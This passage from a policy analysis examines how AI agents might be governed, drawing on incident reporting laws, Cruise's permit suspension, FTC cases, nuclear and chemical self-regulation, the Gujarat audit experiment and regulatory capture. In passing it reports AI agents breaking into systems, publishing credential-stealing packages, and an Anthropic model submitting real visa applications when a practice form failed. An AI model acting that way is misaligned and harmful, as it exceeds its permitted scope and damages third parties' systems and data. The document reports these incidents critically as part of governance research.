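OpenAI's other conduct suggests that this uncertainty matters. In May 2026 its agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. GovAI points out that even a proper report does not lead to an independent investigation, because the EU does not require one.

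Ordinary hacking law also has a gap. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act punishes intentional access to a computer without permission, but OpenAI's staff had not told the agents to attack Hugging Face. LawAI believes prosecutors still have a reasonable argument and should test it in court. It also wants Congress to extend the act to companies that recklessly let their agents break into other people's systems.

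### What the authorities did

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation of the Hugging Face attack. At the end of September he served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Cheng (2026) reported in *Rob Bonta* that he was also "looking very closely" at Anthropic. *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* (Duball) mentions reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, was likely to step up its own inquiry into OpenAI and other developers. Nobody had been obliged to report the attack, so California could investigate it only because OpenAI had made it public.

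A different allegation is a better test of SB 53. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, September 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing its Astra models without publishing promised risk assessments, including one on loss of control. If the accusation is correct, OpenAI may have broken the law by not following its own framework, and the attorney general would not have to show that anyone was harmed. This is the main advantage of turning a voluntary promise into a legal duty. OpenAI was free to drop its promise about robots.txt, but SB 53 requires it to publish and justify any significant change to its framework.

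*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes tests in May and August in which an Anthropic model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications. Nobody processed them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. In response, a White House task force declared that developers must disclose such incidents immediately, and it put a defence official in charge of designing a reporting process. The next day, NIST and two security agencies published voluntary guidance on handling incidents. The task force's demand may carry weight with companies that fear the White House, but it is not a statute and came with no published penalty.

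The number of people who enforce these laws is hard to determine. The Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review (2026) put the proposed 2026–27 budget of California's emergency office at $3 billion, with 1,914 positions. That is far more than the European AI Office's 125 staff, but most of the money is for grants and disaster relief, and the total doesn't show how many employees can assess a report about an AI model.

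The public will have little data until 2027. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* notes that the emergency office must begin publishing anonymised annual incident reports by 1 January 2027. If the thresholds don't change, a report listing no incidents would mean very little.

The attacks have changed some minds. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, asked California in August to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In September the governor signed *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which told officials to consider wider incident reporting, a "kill switch" for the most powerful models and outside auditors working inside the laboratories. The order also gave the state until May 2027 to publish the criteria that outside verifiers must meet. The resulting recommendations,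 summarised in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would have the state set minimum safety standards, but they are not yet law.

### Cruise's driverless permits

California has much more power over driverless cars, because a company needs a permit before putting one on the road. In August 2023 the state let Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, charge for driverless rides across San Francisco at any hour. Eight days later, after a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) got the company to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

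On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. Its software then misread the collision and started to pull the car over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise met DMV officials the next day. The DMV later complained that Cruise had shown them a video that ended when the car first stopped, and that the DMV had learned of the dragging from another agency. Cruise replied that it had played the full video. On 24 October the DMV immediately suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented information about their safety. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

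Cruise later agreed to pay about $2.1 million in fines, a small amount compared with the more than $10 billion General Motors had spent on the company. It agreed to pay $112,500 to California's Public Utilities Commission and $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator. In November 2024 it admitted submitting a false report to the federal regulator and agreed to a criminal fine of $500,000. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

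The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. It also took 22 days to impose, while Visa took two years to penalise Genesco after the investigator's report. The DMV did not have to prove a crime or calculate anyone's losses. Even so, it depended on Cruise for the video and data, and might have acted sooner if it had known about the dragging from the start. Investigators of an AI agent would usually depend on the company's own logs in the same way.

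California still issues permits for self-driving cars in stages, for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and service to the public. A company must also carry $5 million in insurance or an equivalent guarantee. Police have no driver to ticket when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but since July 2026 they have been able to send the manufacturer a notice. The DMV's 2026 rules also let it restrict a company's fleet size, area or speed, so it can penalize minor breaches for which shutting the company down would be excessive.

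A permit for agents would be harder to enforce than one for driverless cars. A driverless car has a number plate, drives on public roads and can't easily leave the state, while anyone with a computer and an open model can start an agent without telling anybody. Permits would work better for a few large developers, or for agents in industries where firms already need a licence, such as banking.

### When a company falsely claims to follow a standard

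The FTC can act against companies that deceive customers, including by falsely claiming to follow a private standard. In 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer" without testing whether its service was as good as a human lawyer's. The company paid $193,000.

Certifiers can deceive customers too. TRUSTe sold seals that websites displayed to show that they met its privacy standards. The FTC alleged that TRUSTe skipped more than 1,000 of its promised annual checks between 2006 and 2013, and TRUSTe settled for $200,000. Similar enforcement could discourage auditors of AI agents from being lenient, though the FTC did not announce the TRUSTe case until 2014.

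The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim of this kind. It usually obtains an order that forbids further deception, and breaking that order can be very expensive. Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 to settle charges that it had violated such an order. An agent company can easily avoid this risk by not mentioning safety testing in its advertising, so the FTC could do little unless customers insisted on such claims.

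### Standards as evidence of reasonable care

Negligence law applies even to a company that has promised nothing. If someone sues over harm caused by an agent, the court will ask whether the company took reasonable care, and an accepted standard helps answer that. The company can cite compliance with the standard in its defence, and the victim can cite non-compliance against it.

However, a company can follow industry standards and still be found liable. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US federal appeals court held the owners of two tugboats liable for coal barges lost in a 1928 storm off the American coast, because the tugboats had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugboat companies supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. A company that kept no logs of its agents' actions could be found liable on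 the same grounds, even if its competitors kept none either.

The break-ins of 2026 should also make some of these claims easier to win. Several leading developers have disclosed that their models broke into real systems during tests, so a company that runs a similar test without isolating its models will struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the harm.

Some legislatures have made the benefit of following a standard more certain. A 2018 Ohio law gives a business a defence against certain claims after a data breach if its security programme reasonably follows a recognised framework, such as NIST's. A similar law for agents would give firms a financial reason to adopt a private standard. Suppose a deployer has a 2% chance each year of losing a $50 million lawsuit. If following the standard halved that chance, the protection would be worth $500,000 a year. The hypothetical deployer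 in the first section needed another $1.7 million a year to make its safety standard worth adopting, so this protection would cover less than a third of the gap.

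## Does industry self-regulation work without a government behind it?

The best studies of hazardous industries suggest that self-regulation usually doesn't work without a government behind it. American chemical companies that joined a voluntary programme did not cut their pollution faster than companies that stayed out, although they may have had fewer accidents. Nuclear plant operators seem to have done much better at policing one another, but a federal agency could shut down any plant that ignored its peers. In an Indian experiment, private auditors became far more honest when the factories they audited no longer chose or paid them. Pollution then fell, but the state could punish factories based on the auditors' reports.

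### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the industry's main US trade association, responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of safety and environmental codes that every member had to adopt.

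The codes listed more than 100 management practices but set no targets for results. Members had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each could decide by how much. They graded their own progress and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently broke the codes, but it expelled nobody in the programme's first decade.

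King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members cut their emissions faster than non-members. Their data came from a federal inventory in which factories report the toxic chemicals they release. It covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its danger, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each factory's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business.

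Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox also analyzed only how companies changed after joining or leaving, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Few companies joined or left, so this second analysis could easily have missed a real effect. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully than other companies, which would make them look dirtier by comparison. Neither analysis showed any benefit from membership.

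The industry's total emissions, weighted for toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The association's members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while the rest of the industry began to improve faster. Without a comparison group, the association could have presented the overall drop as proof that Responsible Care worked.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, re-examined the question using data on 3,278 plants up to 2001. They wanted to account for companies choosing whether to join. Companies that find it hard to cut pollution might join to get help, which would make the programme look less effective than it is, while companies that were going to cut pollution anyway might join for the credit, which would make it look more effective than it is.

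They used influences on a company's decision to join that should not affect the plant they were studying. An earlier draft, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow Chemical. Local pressure to clean up a Dow plant in New Jersey might make the company more willing to join Responsible Care, but it would not directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana. If Louisiana plants whose owners joined for such reasons pollute less than similar plants, the programme is probably the reason.

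Joining the programme raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, compared with similar plants outside it. Plants in the sample were cutting pollution by about 4% a year, so the increase offset roughly three and a half years of reductions.

That figure depends on the assumption that Dow's engineers in New Jersey did not pass on what they learned to colleagues in Louisiana. The earlier draft, which used a somewhat smaller sample, found no change in pollution intensity on average and an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it increased it.

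### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found that Responsible Care did reduce accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method gave a much smaller effect, 0.66 accidents per 100 plants, but even that would have saved $180 million a year.

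A likely explanation is that an explosion wrecks the company's own equipment and injures its own staff, while toxic emissions mostly drift onto other people. The company therefore has its own reasons to follow good advice on preventing explosions. Similarly, a voluntary programme for AI agents might do quite well at preventing failures that embarrass a company in front of its customers, such as an agent deleting a customer's files. It would probably do less to protect the owner of a website that an agent overloads.

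### Why weak performers join

Adverse selection occurs when a programme attracts the wrong members because outsiders cannot tell good ones from bad. Suppose joining a safety programme costs $200,000 a year. A company with a good record stays out because its customers already trust it, so membership would gain it only $100,000. A company with a bad record joins because campaigners and inspectors would start to leave it alone, which is worth $500,000 to it.

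Requiring members to prove that they follow the code can reverse this. If the bad company had to spend another $1 million on repairs to do so, joining for the badge would no longer be worthwhile. The badge would then be a more reliable sign of quality, and so worth more to the good company.

King and Lenox found that companies with high emissions for their line of business were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies in the dirtiest parts of the industry. But larger and better-known companies were also more likely to belong, presumably because they had more to lose from the industry's bad name. They also found that the membership did not get worse over time, with no rush of dirty companies to join after 1990 and no exodus of clean ones.

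A company can also join in good faith and then make less effort once membership has eased the pressure on it. Economists call this moral hazard, and inspections also help against it. The industry replied in The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) that it had replaced the old codes with a modern management system and added a security programme with outside verification. None of the three studies covers the years after that change.

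### How nuclear operators police one another

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Industry leaders formed the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) less than six months later, according to *Creation of Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO)* (Wallace, 2011). American plant operators fund INPO, which evaluates plants, trains staff, analyses accidents and helps struggling operators.

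About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff from other companies, to watch people work for around two weeks. INPO then grades the plant from 1, the best, to 5. It doesn't publish the grades, but its president has traditionally shown them to the industry's chief executives at a private annual meeting, plant by plant. An executive whose plant got a 4 therefore faces peers whose own businesses could be ruined by an accident there.

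A bad grade also costs a plant money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's assessments when it sets premiums. Devanney, a blogger who thinks much more highly of INPO's inspectors than of the government's, points out that a plant outside INPO could hardly get insurance. Operators also insure one another under a federal law, the Price-Anderson Act, which requires all reactor owners to contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's own policy covers. Devanney argues that this "suicide pact" led the industry to create INPO. The pact was probably a minor reason, because in 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor. The maximum is now more than $150 million.

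The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can deal with a company that resists pressure from INPO and its peers. King and Lenox report that INPO had twice given the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and that one of these cases ended in a shutdown. The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needs the agency. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little result. In March 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that control room operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's directors a damning verdict on its managers. Peer pressure worked much better now that the plant was losing money every day, and the two most senior executives soon left.

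### Hostages of each other

In *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard account of INPO, the political scientist Rees judges the industry's self-regulation a surprising success. The title describes the operators' position after Three Mile Island. The public did not distinguish between careful and careless operators, so another accident at any plant might have closed them all. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis 2015) counts 237 plants ordered by American utilities between 1965 and 1978, and 97 cancellations. Rising costs and slower growth in electricity demand explain many of the cancellations, but operators still had good reason to fear one another's mistakes.

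Most utilities also had a local monopoly, so an operator in Ohio lost no customers by showing one in Georgia how to run a safer plant.

But chemical companies shared a reputation too, and Responsible Care did not reduce their pollution. King and Lenox suggest that a trade association can protect its members' reputation without changing their emissions. They also list advantages that Rees saw in the nuclear industry: it had fewer companies, regulation limited competition between them, and the NRC was a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". King later concluded that effective programmes need both an outside threat and impartial checks, according to Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*. INPO had both, while Responsible Care had neither in the years the studies cover.

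INPO's own effect is hard to measure. The average American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000, but the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Every operator joined INPO, so there are no non-members to compare with members. Rees's account is a careful case study, but its evidence on cause and effect is weaker than the evidence on Responsible Care.

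After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a White House commission considered recommending a similar body for offshore drilling. Its co-chairman, Bill Reilly, said the body would be in addition to strong federal regulation, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010).

### Promises made under threat

Mueller and Yoo rely on the threat of law to keep companies honest. In 2000, the economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett explained how such a threat could lead companies to cut pollution voluntarily. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so companies can prevent a campaign by cutting pollution just enough that a law against the rest would not be worth the expense.

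Suppose a new law would be worth $10 million to residents and the campaign for it would cost them $4 million, leaving them $6 million ahead. If companies voluntarily make cuts worth slightly more than $6 million, the law would add less than the campaign would cost, so the residents have no reason to campaign. They end up a little better off than if they had campaigned for the law, and the companies avoid the last and most expensive cuts. But if campaigning would cost $9 million, the companies need to offer only a little over $1 million, so badly organised citizens get very little from self-regulation.

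Maxwell and his co-authors also compared American states and found that toxic emissions fell more where more people belonged to conservation groups. That fits the theory, though those states may also have had stricter inspectors.

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003, some of which had committed to police themselves. Those facilities were more likely to keep the commitment when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to keep it if they had made it under an explicit threat of sanctions or had a poor compliance record. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

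A related paper by the same researchers examined a federal programme for companies that police themselves. On average, accidental toxic releases fell at the facilities that joined, and regulators inspected them less. But Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) reports that the facilities that most needed to improve did not, and that the benefit appeared only at those with clean records.

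The finding about threats may not contradict the comparison of states, though it seems at odds with Mueller and Yoo. A manager facing a specific penalty can often avoid it by signing a promise, and then has little reason to do more. Members of conservation groups could look up a factory's emissions in the public inventory, so a promise alone would not have satisfied them. Short and Toffel could not assign threats at random, so the threatened facilities may also have differed in ways they did not measure. AI agents have no comparable inventory, so the public would usually have to take a company's word.

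### The Gujarat audit experiment

Environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had the same conflict of interest as card-security assessors who are paid by the merchants they assess. Since 1996 the most polluting factories had needed a yearly audit, and each factory hired and paid its own auditor. A proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories paid about 24,000 on average, so many auditors evidently weren't doing all the tests.

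Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, describe how they and the state's pollution regulator tested an alternative. They took 473 factories in and around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat, and drew lots to put 233 under new rules for 2009 and 2010. The other 240 carried on as before. The new rules made four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
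- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning.
- In the second year, the fee depended on accuracy and ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees.

The old system was almost useless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the legal limit for particulates, a dangerous form of air pollution, when the true figure was 59%. They placed 73% of factories just below the limit, but the independent engineers found only 19% there. Auditors lied most about the pollutants the regulator punished most often.

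Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit, according to a summary of the final results by Duflo and colleagues. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more honest at the factories that did not choose them, so the improvement came from the rules rather than from better auditors.

An early version of the paper by Duflo and colleagues explains the change with a simple model. A factory can clean up, pay the fine or buy a false report. The extra price that an auditor needs for lying is

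*qV* − *D*

where *q* is the chance that someone catches the lie, *V* is the future business the auditor would then lose, and *D* is the extra business that a reputation for leniency brings. Take an auditor with 500,000 rupees of future business, 50,000 of it due to leniency. If the chance of being caught is 2%, the price is minus 40,000 rupees, so the auditor would lie at a discount. At 20% it is plus 50,000. A factory that can clean up for 30,000 rupees will then do so, provided that the fine is higher than that.

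Pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about 28%. The share of readings within the limit barely changed, and nearly all of the fall came from the dirtiest factories. These factories responded most because honest audits exposed them to the harshest penalties. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where a factory slightly exceeded a limit, but in more than 70% of cases where a factory exceeded it tenfold.

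The researchers also arranged for the regulator to inspect a random half of a larger group of factories more often, raising the average from 1.4 visits a year to 3.1. Citations more than doubled, but costly penalties hardly increased. In a preliminary analysis, pollution did not fall significantly. More frequent inspections apparently do little when serious punishment remains unlikely.

The experiment tested the changes as a package, so it cannot show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues estimated the extra cost at about $580 per factory per year and the value of the cleaner air and water at roughly $7,300, but they call both figures tentative. Gujarat adopted random assignment and rechecking in January 2015, according to 3ie, which funded the research. In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) made random assignment a national rule for environmental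 auditors, but left the fees to later guidelines. If factories negotiate and pay the fees, auditors may again have a reason to please them.

### How much of this applies to AI agents

Like the nuclear operators, the leading AI developers are few in number and share a reputation. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, and within months California was considering tougher rules for every large developer. A developer that takes safety seriously therefore has a selfish reason to care how its rivals run their tests.

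AI developers also have reasons to keep quiet about their failures. They compete for the same customers, which the nuclear utilities mostly did not, and a frank account of a failure might reveal what an unreleased model can do. Antitrust law limits how far competitors can punish one another, as it did for the chemical association. The industry also has no dependable equivalent of the NRC, since the federal interventions of 2026 followed no published standard and California's fines are too small to deter a large developer.

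The companies that deploy agents are in a much weaker position to police one another, because there are thousands of them in unrelated businesses. When a travel agency's agent leaks passport numbers, few people will think worse of a hospital that uses agents to book appointments, so the hospital has no reason to supervise the travel agency. INPO inspects a few dozen sites, but no industry body could spend two weeks at every company that uses an agent. An industry body could easily offer deployers a safety badge without checking them, but that would invite the adverse selection seen in Responsible Care.

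People who run open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, can stay out of industry self-regulation. A nuclear plant that didn't belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) would struggle to get insurance, but someone running an agent on a home computer doesn't need insurance or the good opinion of other operators.

The safety of an agent is also harder to measure. In Gujarat, an engineer could take a second water sample and compare it with the auditor's figure and a legal limit. Nobody has agreed on a similar number for agents, whose behaviour can vary between runs and change with every model update. Two honest auditors might disagree, so there would be no firm basis for paying a bonus for accuracy.

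Some requirements are easier to recheck. An inspector can test whether a stop control works, whether the logs are complete, and whether an agent can open files its task doesn't require. The Gujarat rules could apply to these requirements almost unchanged, and developers would pay into a common fund that hires the auditors. Finding enough auditors may be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, while the AI testing organisation METR has only about 30 people working mainly on agents. If only two or three organisations can do the work, assigning them at random makes little difference, and most of the benefit would have to come from the common fund and the surprise rechecks.

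## Which rule-writers are easier for industry to capture?

Industry can capture both private standards bodies and government agencies, and nobody has shown which is easier. Companies often sit on the committees that write private standards, so they can shape the wording directly. An agency makes its own decisions, but it relies on industry for information and sometimes lets companies check their own products. Agencies keep better public records, so researchers have found more evidence about them.

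### How capture works

The economist George Stigler set out the modern theory of capture in "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), arguing that industries usually acquire regulation for their own benefit. For example, the US board that controlled airline routes had not let any new major airline start since 1938.

Stigler's reasoning depends on who finds it worthwhile to get involved. Suppose that each year a weaker testing rule would save five AI developers $10 million each and cost 100 million users 80 cents each. The users would lose $80 million in total, and the developers would gain $50 million. But a developer would still pay a team of lawyers to get the weaker rule, while users have little reason to read a draft regulation to save 80 cents.

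The simplest way to capture a rule-writer is to hold seats or votes on it. A company can also capture one by supplying expertise and paperwork that nobody else can match. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, called this "information capture" in 2010. US agencies must respond to every significant comment on a proposed rule, because a court may strike the rule down if they don't. Companies can therefore, without bribery or lies, send in so much technical material that officials spend their time answering it and other groups lack the resources to read it.

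A company can also threaten to leave. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the AI Act, though he withdrew the threat within days. Leaving a standards body often costs a company far less than leaving a large market. In 2004 engineers from Apple, Mozilla and Opera set up a rival group after the World Wide Web Consortium rejected their plans for HTML, the language of web pages. Browser makers followed the rival group, and in 2019 the consortium agreed to let it maintain the standard.

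### Who writes the AI Act's standards?

The private organisations CEN and CENELEC run JTC 21, the committee that writes the AI Act's harmonised standards, and do not publish its membership. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, searched LinkedIn and public documents and found 143 people who said they took part in the committee.

| Background | People | Share |
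|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The count misses anyone who doesn't advertise their work online, and consultants have more reason than most to advertise. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission said that more than 200 experts had registered, but acknowledged that industry was still the majority. In February 2026, however, it told the Ombudsman about a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. It gave no response rate, and an independent expert may well be a consultant with corporate clients. The Commission also said it had no official statistics, so nobody can say with confidence whether industry has a majority.

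Coordination may matter more than headcount. A multinational with offices in several EU countries can join each country's delegation. One expert told Corporate Europe Observatory about a meeting where people from seven countries voiced similar opinions, adding that "they all have the same line manager". Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees on the committee, while most European companies had one.

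Companies can also supply the first draft. Kris Shrishak, a civil liberties researcher who took part in the work, said drafting often starts from an empty page and a call for contributions. A company that has an internal policy can submit it, and the closer the final standard is to that policy, the less the company has to change.

National standards bodies, not companies, vote on the final text, and the European Commission decides whether to give it legal effect. Seven Commission officials observe the committee. The Commission rejected an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, for the AI Act's rules on quality management because that standard addresses risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to health, safety and rights. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems, including with the level of technical detail.

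Gardhouse and colleagues argue that industry's role in writing these standards could weaken the limits on AI agents. That is a reasonable worry, but the minutes and working papers are confidential, so outsiders cannot trace a weak clause to the company that proposed it.

### A safety code used against a rival

The clearest case of capture at a private body needed only two well-placed people. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) writes boiler safety codes that most American states have adopted as law. In 1971 a small company called Hydrolevel was winning customers from McDonnell & Miller, the dominant maker of devices that shut off a boiler's fuel when its water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a time delay.

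A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee responsible for that part of the code. He and the subcommittee's chairman planned a letter asking whether the code allowed a time delay, and his company sent it to ASME. ASME's staff passed it to the chairman, who drafted the reply himself. It went out on ASME's letterhead and implied that a device with a delay might be unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then used it to discourage customers from buying Hydrolevel's product.

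Hydrolevel complained and got a partial correction in 1972, but it never recovered and eventually sold its assets for scrap. It sued in 1975. The other defendants settled, and in 1982 the US Supreme Court held ASME liable under antitrust law, even though ASME had gained nothing from the scheme. The court reasoned that ASME had given the two men the authority they abused and was best placed to prevent the abuse. ASME later paid about $4.75 million.

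ASME had about 90,000 members, but the scheme depended on a routine letter that hardly any of them would have seen. A body that certified AI agents would probably answer many routine questions too, such as whether a new kind of log satisfied its rules. An employee of one developer who wrote the answers could use them to harm a competitor.

### Agencies that rely on industry

In a 2011 paper, Wagner and two co-authors studied 90 US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules on toxic air pollution. They went through the agency's files and counted meetings, telephone calls and letters as well as formal comments. Mueller and Yoo's figure of 170 informal contacts from industry for every one from public interest groups comes from this study. Much of this contact happened before the EPA had published a proposal, when officials were still choosing their approach.

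Industry also dominated the formal comment period, sending 81% of the comments. Public interest groups sent 4%, and none on about half of the rules. Most of the significant changes the EPA made after receiving comments weakened the rules.

Some imbalance is unavoidable, because the EPA cannot regulate a chemical plant without asking how the plant works. Industry may also have corrected real mistakes in the drafts. The study is therefore stronger evidence of unequal access than of bad rules. But officials who hear from only one side have trouble telling a correction from a self-serving claim, as would an agency that learned about AI agents mainly from their developers.

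The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) went further and let Boeing do much of the checking. From 2009 a unit of about 1,500 Boeing employees could approve parts of the company's designs on the FAA's behalf. The FAA initially delegated 28 of the 87 certification plans for the 737 MAX to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general.

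Boeing's 737 MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a reading from a single sensor. During development Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but FAA officials did not fully understand the change. Faulty sensor readings triggered the software on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the resulting crashes killed 346 people. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA group that set pilot training requirements.

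A congressional investigation found a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees who did this work for the FAA reported feeling undue pressure. Congress tightened the system in 2020, for example by requiring the FAA to approve each employee Boeing appoints.

Delegation may not have caused the crashes on its own. The FAA had delegated work to manufacturers for decades while flying became much safer, and its own engineers might have missed the flaw too. But Boeing paid the people who checked its work, and it knew far more about the aircraft than the FAA did. An agency with too few AI specialists would be tempted to make a similar arrangement with developers.

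### Lobbying and election money

Companies can also bypass an agency by trying to influence the legislature. Federal disclosures show that Meta spent about $26 million on lobbying in 2025, on AI and many other subjects, while OpenAI and Anthropic spent about $3 million each. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state laws on AI, raised $125 million that year. Its donors included the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. One of its first targets was Alex Bores, who had sponsored New York's RAISE Act. But in early 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who want AI safety rules.

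This spending has had mixed results. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws, which several large technology companies had lobbied for. Industry did better in New York. Legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with maximum penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Technology companies lobbied the governor, who negotiated changes that cut the maximums to $1 million and $3 million.

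In Europe, campaigners made similar complaints about the code of practice for general-purpose models. In *Coded for Privileged Access*, Corporate Europe Observatory accuses large technology companies of weakening the code. Digital Watch's *Big Tech accused of undue influence over EU AI Code* lists Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI among the companies said to have had privileged access. Meta then refused to sign the code, so it evidently didn't get everything it wanted.

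### When a government captures a standard

Government agencies can also have an interest in a weak standard. The US National Security Agency (NSA) both protects American communications and spies on foreign ones. In the early 2000s it promoted a method of generating random numbers called Dual_EC_DRBG. Encryption depends on random numbers being unpredictable, because anyone who can predict them can work out the keys. ISO adopted the method in 2005 and NIST in 2006.

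The method uses two published points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*, and a secret number, *s*. It releases most of the digits of one coordinate of *sQ* as its random output. It then calculates *sP*, which supplies the next secret number. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knew a number *e* such that *P* = *eQ*. Then

*e*(*sQ*) = *s*(*eQ*) = *sP*

That person could multiply one output by *e* to get the next secret number, and from it every later output. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try.

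Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out at a conference in August 2007, working from the public design. They could not tell whether anyone knew *e*, and the standard contained no explanation of how the points were chosen. NIST kept the method anyway. In September 2013 newspapers reported, based on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, that the NSA had worked to weaken encryption standards. NIST then advised people to stop using Dual_EC_DRBG and dropped it from its draft guidance in April 2014, nearly eight years after adopting it and more than six and a half years after the researchers' warning.

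A panel of outside experts concluded in 2014 that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise. The NSA had many more cryptographers than NIST, so it could influence NIST's standards without a majority of votes. It also reportedly paid the security company RSA $10 million to make Dual EC, a random-number generator in one of those standards, the default in one of RSA's products. NIST is now working on identity and authorisation for AI agents, which also depend on cryptography, so it will need enough experts of its own to question the NSA's advice.

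### Antitrust law as a check and an obstacle

Competitors who meet to write a standard could also agree to fix prices or shut out a rival. In the United States, section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Lawfare explains that courts treat price fixing as illegal in itself but judge most other agreements by weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. In 2004 Congress limited the damages that standards development organisations can face if they notify the government of their work, but this protection does not cover the companies that take part.

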